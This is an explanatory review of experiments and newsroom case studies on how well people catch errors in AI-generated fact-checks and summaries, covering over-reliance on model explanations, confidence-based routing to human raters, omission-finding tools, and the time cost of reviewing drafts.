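The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, because accuracy counts two very different mistakes alike. For every 100 answers, the calculated shares give:

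| Mistake | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answer rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 17 | 19 |

People with explanations almost never rejected a right answer, which offset much of the effect of accepting wrong ones. But accepting a wrong answer is the more serious mistake for a fact-checker, who may publish it, whereas rejecting a right one means losing a few minutes looking it up again. People accepted far more wrong answers with the explanations than with the full article. With the passages, they accepted slightly fewer than with the article and needed 28% less time.

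### Why long answers fared worse

The kind of help people were given made no significant difference to their accuracy on short answers, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than people given explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people given passages, although that difference could be due to chance.

One article described how feeding predators had helped the capercaillie, a large grouse. The correct summary said that predators had taken 22% of nests instead of 53%, and that the number of chicks per hen had risen by 130%. The wrong summary reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in sightings of predators. Someone checking the wrong summary has to find the two correct results in the article and make sure that the other two don't appear anywhere in it. Three paragraphs may not be enough for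 that, and a model's explanation lets the person skip the search.

People given explanations accepted more of the long answers than the other groups did, while people given passages accepted fewer than those given the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that the people given explanations were avoiding effort and that the people given passages rejected whatever they could not confirm. The analysis was exploratory, and they did not test either suggestion.

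According to older research on automation, people still have to think about the information when a machine only gathers it. When the machine also recommends a decision, they tend to become complacent and lose track of the details they would need to notice an error. Retrieved passages only provide information, while a model's explanation also offers a conclusion.

Part of the effect may come from what Irons and colleagues told people. They described the explanation as a check by "a different AI" of whether the answer was correct, but they had asked the model to justify the answer, right or wrong. People might have been warier had they known this. However, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead of justifying it, which must have helped people reject the answer. A newsroom should at least avoid asking a model to justify an answer and then treating the result as a second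 opinion.

People who were shown the explanations did not report trusting them more than the other groups trusted the passages or the full article. But they rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the passage group and 4.1 in the full-article group. The answers were of the same quality in all three groups.

People can also over-rely on a model even after doubting its answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people recruited from two universities worked on tasks, including summarising an article, with a version of GPT-4 whose answers contained planted errors. People who let more errors through tended to skip the initial reading and paste whole sections of the model's text. Some hesitated over an error and asked the model a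 follow-up question, but then accepted it anyway. People who let fewer errors through read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. These are correlations, so more careful people may simply be more likely both to work this way and to catch errors.

### Doctors and supporting citations

The best evidence about professionals comes from medicine. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians working in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from Llama 4 Scout with passages it had cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could change their own answer.

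The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and only one physician did worse overall. But the counts imply that the model alone was right about 87% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by always following it.

Chanda and colleagues calculated both reliance measures, then split them by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported the model's answer.

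| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supports it | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The physicians almost always kept their own right answer when they saw no support for a wrong one, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. This large difference isn't visible in the totals, where their judgement looks fairly balanced. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that decides the question.

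The fall from 92% to 35% does not measure the effect of adding a citation, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after seeing the model's answer, and a physician who was unsure of a question may have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to defer to the model. The two percentages also come from only 48 decisions, although their confidence intervals do not overlap. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from reconsidering.

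### Experiments with better results

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *CANDY*. They asked 48 people at four levels of education to check 140 Chinese claims, alone or with help from Baidu's search engine, GPT-4o, or GPT-4o with web search. The table gives accuracy on the 70 claims that postdate GPT-4o's training data, which are closer to those a fact-checker handles daily.

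| Help | Elementary school | Middle school | Undergraduate | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 66% | 72% | 73% |
| Search engine | 72% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 77% | 79% | 85% | 87% |

GPT-4o raised accuracy by between 6 and 21 points at every education level, on both older and newer claims. It scored 71% by itself on the newer claims, and every group that used it scored higher. People must therefore have corrected more of its mistakes than they added of their own, unlike the physicians who used Llama 4 Scout.

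In Guo and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o did not consistently help more than the search engine, although they say it did. Undergraduates did slightly better with search on the newer claims, as did people with master's degrees on the older ones. Each figure comes from only three people, so gaps of a point or two are not meaningful. The gain over working alone is more believable because it appears in all eight comparisons.

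That gain is consistent with Si and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers did better with ChatGPT's explanations than with no help. Guo and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the claims GPT-4o got wrong, so their study can't show how much people over-relied on it. A professional wouldn't rate a claim without looking anything up, so the comparison between GPT-4o and the search engine is more relevant, and that difference was small.

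*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that explanations need not do harm. In the study, 208 crowdworkers saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, each with a verdict from Qwen2.5 14B, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could click to open. Half the verdicts were wrong. The crowdworkers had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

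Participants followed 39.5% of the model's wrong verdicts when given an explanation of the verdict, 35.5% when given no explanation, and 32.1% when given an explanation of why the model was uncertain. None of these differences was statistically significant. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similarly small effect in another experiment, in which people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

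Easy access to the evidence probably explains much of the contrast with the CSIRO experiment, where people who saw an explanation could not open the article. All but three of Warren and colleagues' 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas in earlier studies that linked to outside sites, people followed the links 10% to 28% of the time. Several of the 208 wrote that comparing an explanation with the evidence had helped them find errors in the model's logic.

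Explanations still reduced how much people read. People opened all the evidence 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one. Reading less did no measurable harm here, but it could if the missing qualification were in the second document. The choice people faced may also have made them more cautious, because "do more research" is an easier answer than "the model is wrong".

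### Readers and headlines in 2024

Before testing models on PolitiFact's archive, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues studied how ordinary readers respond to a model's fact-checks (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024). They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline, and others saw one by a person.

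The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines, but its fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance.

ChatGPT did poorly on the true headlines. It confirmed only three of the 20, called four false and was unsure about the rest. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by about 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by nine points, so some readers apparently took its doubt as a sign that the story might be true. The human fact-checks had helped mainly by persuading people to believe true headlines, which ChatGPT seldom did.

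A current model with web search would confirm far more true headlines, so the overall result is now mostly of historical interest. How people respond to an "unsure" verdict still matters to organisations such as DUBAWA, whose chatbots give verdicts directly to the public.

### Would fact-checkers do better?

Irons and colleagues expect that experts who care about the quality of their data may be less willing to accept a model's explanation. Unlike the people in these experiments, fact-checkers can also open any source, call an official, and take longer than a minute. An American journalist told Warren and colleagues in 2024 that she would click through to every source, which few crowdworkers do.

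The physicians' results show that expertise and opening the citations may not be enough. The physicians knew the field and had to judge every cited passage before they could give a final answer. However, Chanda and colleagues had hidden the names of the sources, which a fact-checker relies on. They had also highlighted the sentences relevant to the question, which saved reading time but may have drawn attention away from the rest of the passage.

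A fact-checker who goes straight to the cited figures in the migration office's table could miss its footnote in the same way.

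## Human vetting: which arrangements catch more errors, and at what cost

A newsroom can decide which model output a person checks, what the person sees beside it, and how many people look at it. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested all three choices in experiments published in 2025 and revised in 2026.

The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A sentence counted as accurate only if every factual claim in it was accurate, and the correct rating was the majority verdict of three specially trained raters. Paid members of the public, who could search the web, gave the correct rating 75.1% of the time. A fact-checking model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has since been replaced, did so 87.7% of the time. It split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence, quoted the relevant passages and explained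 its rating.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

Asking these raters to redo all the model's work would have made the results worse, because even a majority vote among several of them was right only 84.7% of the time. Routing by confidence sends people only the cases where the model's confidence is lowest and keeps its other ratings.

The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs that broke the required format. They measured confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common rating. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs rated a sentence accurate, confidence was 61%. People checked the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, on which the model was right only about 60% of the time.

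| Who rated the sentences | Sentences | Rated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model, where it was surer | 1,638 | about 1,513 |
| Majority of several people, shown the model's evidence | 280 | about 237 |
| Total | 1,918 | about 1,750 (91%) |

The model alone rated about 1,682 sentences correctly, so routing added 68 correct ratings. Each of the 280 sentences needed about five human ratings, and people completed just under 15 an hour, so the work took roughly 100 hours, or an hour and a half for each extra correct rating. Much of the benefit came from voting, since individual raters were right on 75% of the 280 sentences and majorities on 84.5%. With one rater per sentence, overall accuracy would have been about 90%.

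Routing still left about 168 ratings wrong, about 125 of them on sentences that no person had checked. It therefore suits work such as sorting a long list of claims, where a newsroom can tolerate some errors, but it's a poor way to decide which sentences of a finished article an editor can skip. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so it may work less well on new ones.

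A model's stated confidence would probably be a worse guide than repeated runs, since the models in the second Lenz test reported high confidence for most claims.

### What to show the person checking

The DeepMind team also tested which parts of the model's output to show people. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated difficult sentences with different kinds of help or none. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

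| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model's rating right | Model's rating wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the model's reasoning and ratings | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |

(A chart caption in the paper puts accuracy without help at 69.3%, but the text gives 67.3%, which fits the other two columns. The 45% is a calculation from the rest of its row.)

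Search results with quoted evidence were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They improved accuracy when the model was right and did not measurably reduce it when the model was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and ratings made people even better at confirming correct ratings but much worse at catching wrong ones. In the CSIRO experiment, people likewise accepted far more wrong answers when shown an explanation than when shown passages from the source.

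Search results without selected quotations made little difference, with people scoring 68.7%. People who saw opposing arguments, one for each rating, did no better, scoring 64.9%. They did not over-rely on the model, but they also gained nothing from it when it was right. The two arguments together were twice as long as any other kind of help, and some people may have ignored them.

Neither warnings nor bonus pay stopped people from relying too much on the model. The researchers told people in several places that its output could mislead them. In a follow-up, they offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who was right at least 80% of the time. Among people working without the model's help, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences the model had got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%). But people who saw the model's reasoning and ratings still over-relied on it, even with the bonus on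 offer. An editor's reminder to be careful with AI output probably won't do much.

Every kind of help made the DeepMind raters slower. Passages did save time in the CSIRO experiment, but there they replaced a full article, whereas the DeepMind raters without help could choose how much to look up.

### When the raters had more practice

The researchers later repeated the comparison with the same pool of raters, many of whom had become better at the task. On the 280 sentences, raters without help now scored 74.1%. Showing them quoted evidence no longer improved accuracy, and the fullest display, which included evidence, reasoning, ratings and a confidence score, lowered it to 70.0%.

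Routing still worked when a majority of practised raters decided the difficult sentences, with overall accuracy of 90.3% without help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the fullest display. These results also cast some doubt on how much the evidence had contributed to the earlier 91%. Unassisted raters in the first round had brought overall accuracy to 89.3%, but the raters who saw evidence came later and included people with more experience, so some of the difference may come from practice.

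Professional fact-checkers are probably more like the practised raters than the new ones. If so, a newsroom can't assume that a tool that helps interns will also help senior staff, and it has good reason to hide the model's verdict until the checker has formed a view. A stronger model could change this, because its reasoning would be wrong less often.

The experiments provide little evidence on how well people catch omissions, because participants judged one sentence at a time. For example, they could rate "Asylum applications doubled" as accurate whether or not a footnote about renewals accompanied it.

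### Helping reviewers find what is missing

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built software to help reviewers find information that summaries of medical documents left out. It scores every sentence in a document for how important it is and how likely the summary is to have omitted it, then highlights the sentences that score high on both. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries and GPT-5 mini scored the sentences.

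In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without the software's highlights and 60.3% with them. Counting omissions that only the software picked out raises the second figure to 79.0%. Reviews took no longer with the highlights. The 60.3% is the safer figure for a newsroom, because a highlighted sentence doesn't help if the reviewer passes over it.

How much the software highlights depends heavily on the document. It marked about a quarter of the source for short radiology reports, but an average of 236 sentences out of 359 for long hospital records. A checker with that much to read might as well read the whole document. The software also learned what was important from clinicians' summaries, but a fact-checker's claim can depend on a sentence that no ordinary summary would include.

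A newsroom could instead ask other models to criticise a draft. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems or configurations between March and June 2026. The best, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 errors. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the benefit came from using different systems.

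All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader might have asked about the missing statement.

The models were cheap to run, but their output was long. GPT-5.5 cost about $3 for the ten papers and produced 512 comments, which would take a person 17 hours to review at two minutes each. Some of the comments will have correctly identified flaws already in the papers, but Litvak did not check how many were false alarms.

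People may be less likely than models to overlook omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. So it makes sense for a newsroom with limited time to have software check dates and links while people look for what the draft leaves out.

### Norwegian newsrooms in an election year

Experiments fix the task and the time available, which newsrooms cannot do. *The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) uses Norway's parliamentary election of September 2025 as its test case. It draws on 13 interviews, held between January and November, with nine people at the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet. Four were managers in charge of AI, interviewed before and after the election, and five were journalists who described their work on party selection quizzes, which match voters to parties.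 Readers completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

In January, three of the four newsrooms planned chatbots to answer questions about politics, perhaps in place of the quizzes. By the summer, all four had dropped their plans for AI-powered quizzes. They could not make the systems accurate enough for an election with 22 parties, and readers in tests showed little interest.

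NRK and TV2 had also hoped to use AI to fact-check live debates. NRK's system could not tell which claims were worth checking. Its manager estimated that a debate might contain 300 claims, of which journalists would want to check three. TV2's manager said the technology was "simply not good enough". In another project, NRK considered having AI check claims in TikTok videos, but the manager pointed out that staff could not go through 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks by hand, just as they could not go through 10,000 videos.

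Journalists used AI behind the scenes to make the quizzes. TV2 gave the job to a student intern, who used an internal tool and Google's NotebookLM to search the party programmes. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but did not consistently do so when it looked right. The quiz had "four or five errors", which she put down to not having checked properly or to mistakes over definitions.

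The intern also missed a slanted phrase in a question the AI had written. An economics journalist who read the quiz recognised "working capital" as a term that opponents of Norway's wealth tax use in their arguments, and the intern removed it. To spot the slant, she needed to know which side used the term, because comparing it with a party programme could have shown only a perfect match.

At NRK, the most experienced quiz maker in the study gave up on the AI tool because correcting its errors took longer than doing the work himself. NRK had already added more parties and questions because it expected AI to save time, which left him with "an insane amount of work". Dagbladet's journalist had a better experience putting the same questions to two AI systems and checking the facts wherever their answers differed. This is a simple form of routing and has the same weakness, since nobody checks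 the answer when both systems make the same mistake.

### Can reviewers lose the expertise they need?

Reisjå and Løvlie argue that newsrooms are heading for a Catch-22. They depend on experienced journalists to catch the tools' mistakes, but if the tools take over the work that gives journalists this experience, fewer people will be able to catch those mistakes. The argument draws on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that operators of automated systems lose skills they rarely use.

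The interviews support part of this. None of the quiz makers at TV2, VG and Dagbladet had made a quiz before or had much experience of political journalism, and some might not have got the job without AI. The intern's case shows how much a review can depend on one colleague with the right knowledge and the time to read. Dagbladet's journalist did not know whether the colleagues who checked his quiz had used AI for the check, so it may have been less independent than it looked.

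These cases don't show that anyone's skills declined. Ten months is a short time, and the researchers did not test journalists' skills before and after. TV2's intern had never covered the wealth tax, so she hadn't forgotten its politics. Without a count of errors in earlier quizzes, we also can't tell whether AI made the 2025 quizzes worse. NRK's quiz maker may have dropped the tool because it was poor, because he was fast, or both.

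Reisjå was on leave from a job at NRK during the study, which helped her get access but brought her close to the people she was assessing. She and Løvlie acknowledge the risk of bias and call for research that analyses the published content as well.

The DeepMind raters got better at checking as the experiments went on, which suggests that regular checking can build skill even when some of it involves AI. This is weak evidence against the Catch-22, because the researchers did not separate practice with the model from practice without it, and rating single sentences is a narrower skill than covering tax policy. A newsroom that wants to avoid the problem could have junior staff do some fact-checks without AI and compare their error rates over time.

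### What newsroom rules require

Most organisations respond to these risks by requiring a person to take responsibility. Fengler (2026), in *Fact-checking*, reports on a comparison of AI guidelines at 18 fact-checking organisations. The guidelines call for human oversight and accountability, and often ban automated content production. Under Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work*, at least one person reviews anything produced with AI before publication, and staff fully verify AI-assisted research before using it. NewsGuard describes its journalism as the work of human analysts, with several layers of editing and fact-checking.

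Written rules on AI have spread quickly. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey of February 2026, 50.4% of organisations had formal guidelines, up from 32% a year earlier, and another 27% were writing them. Only 4.6% said they did not tell readers when AI had played a significant part in a fact-check, while 40% said they did and 51.5% said the question did not apply to them.

A review rule can fail if it doesn't specify which sources the reviewer must open. All four Norwegian newsrooms required a person to approve AI-generated content, but TV2's quiz still contained errors. Full Fact's requirement to verify research before using it is stricter than a final read-through, because an editor who sees only the finished article is unlikely to notice that the writer never opened a source. Rules could also require reviewers to record whether they used AI, so that two people relying on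 the same model don't count as two checks.

### When a draft saves time

Thorough review takes time, which is what the tools are supposed to save. A draft saves time only if:

prompting and waiting + review + repair < doing the work by hand

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that prompting, waiting and review limit how much time a model can save, however good it is. He calculates that in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, review time alone would have limited GPT-5 to 3.6 times an expert's speed even if all its work had been right. OpenAI's researchers, allowing for time spent redoing failed work, put the speedup at 1.12 to 1.39 times.

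The easiest way to make a tool look faster is to review its output less. The example below uses invented numbers. A newsroom needs three hours to write a fact-check by hand and tries two ways of using a model's draft.

| | By hand | Draft, full review | Draft, quick review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 180 min | – | – |
| Prompting and waiting | – | 15 min | 15 min |
| Review | – | 70 min | 20 min |
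| Repair | – | 40 min | 15 min |
| Total | 180 min | 125 min | 50 min |
| Serious errors published per 100 articles | 2 | 3 | 12 |

With full review, the draft saves 55 minutes. If its argument were so weak that repairing it took 100 minutes, the total would be 185 minutes, longer than working without the draft. QRAFT's expert readers raised a similar concern, saying that a complete draft would save them little time.

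Quick review saves another 75 minutes per article, partly because a reviewer who finds fewer errors has less to repair. Over 100 articles, it saves 7,500 minutes but results in nine more published errors. The newsroom saves time overall only if each of those errors takes less than about 833 minutes (7,500 ÷ 9), or 14 hours, to put right. Lijo calls this kind of figure the break-even defect cost.

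A serious mistake could plausibly take fourteen hours to correct, since it can mean answering complaints, checking the writer's other articles and perhaps paying a lawyer. Some harm can't be measured in staff time, such as damage to a person whom an article wrongly accuses of lying. Lijo therefore leaves readers to decide how heavily to weigh an error. The calculation is still useful because it requires a newsroom that reports time savings to count its errors too.

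Misplaced trust in the model makes quick review more likely. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking figures in AI-written financial briefs. When he told the reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The result doesn't show how people would behave, but an editor who has just read about a model's excellent benchmark score may also be tempted to check less.

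### A vetting procedure

Reviewers can divide their time according to the errors a draft is likely to contain. Suppose a model writes, "Asylum applications doubled in a year, from 8,000 to 16,000, because the government relaxed its rules."

1. **Open the source.** Compare each figure, date and quotation with the page cited for it. This catches hallucinations. The migration office's table does give 8,000 and 16,000.
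2. **Restore who said it.** Find the speaker behind every opinion, prediction and explanation. Here, the model took the cause from an opposition politician's speech, so the sentence should attribute it to her. This reverses attribution loss.
3. **Look for dropped conditions.** Before returning to the draft, list the source's period, population, definitions and exclusions, then look for each one in the draft. The list would include the footnote on renewals. This step targets omission and overgeneralisation.
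4. **Search for evidence the draft lacks.** Ask the office how many of the 16,000 applications were renewals, and find out whether the rules changed before or after the number rose. No comparison with the cited sources would answer either question.

Opening the source has the most experimental support, from the CSIRO and DeepMind studies, but their participants were members of the public. The physicians who used Llama 4 Scout often abandoned a right answer when a cited passage only seemed to support a wrong one. The checker needs to judge whether the passage settles the point, and should do so before reading the model's rating.

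The support for listing conditions comes from medicine, and mostly from software such as Fox and colleagues' list-first checks. In one version, the software listed a consultation's facts without access to the clinical note, so the note could not influence the list. A fact-checker can get the same protection by making the list before reading the draft closely. Clinicians who used *CARE*'s highlights also found more omissions, but no experiment appears to have asked fact-checkers to write such lists.

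The case for restoring attribution and searching for missing evidence rests on professional judgement, and nobody appears to have measured how many errors either practice catches. Hagar and colleagues recommended restoring attribution, which follows from ordinary reporting practice. Fact-checkers already search for missing evidence by phoning officials and looking for other explanations, but the DeepMind experiments tested only search results that the model had chosen.

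No one appears to have tested the four steps together or timed them. A newsroom could do this by planting a few errors of each type in old drafts, as Litvak did with psychology papers, and recording which step catches each error and how long each step takes.
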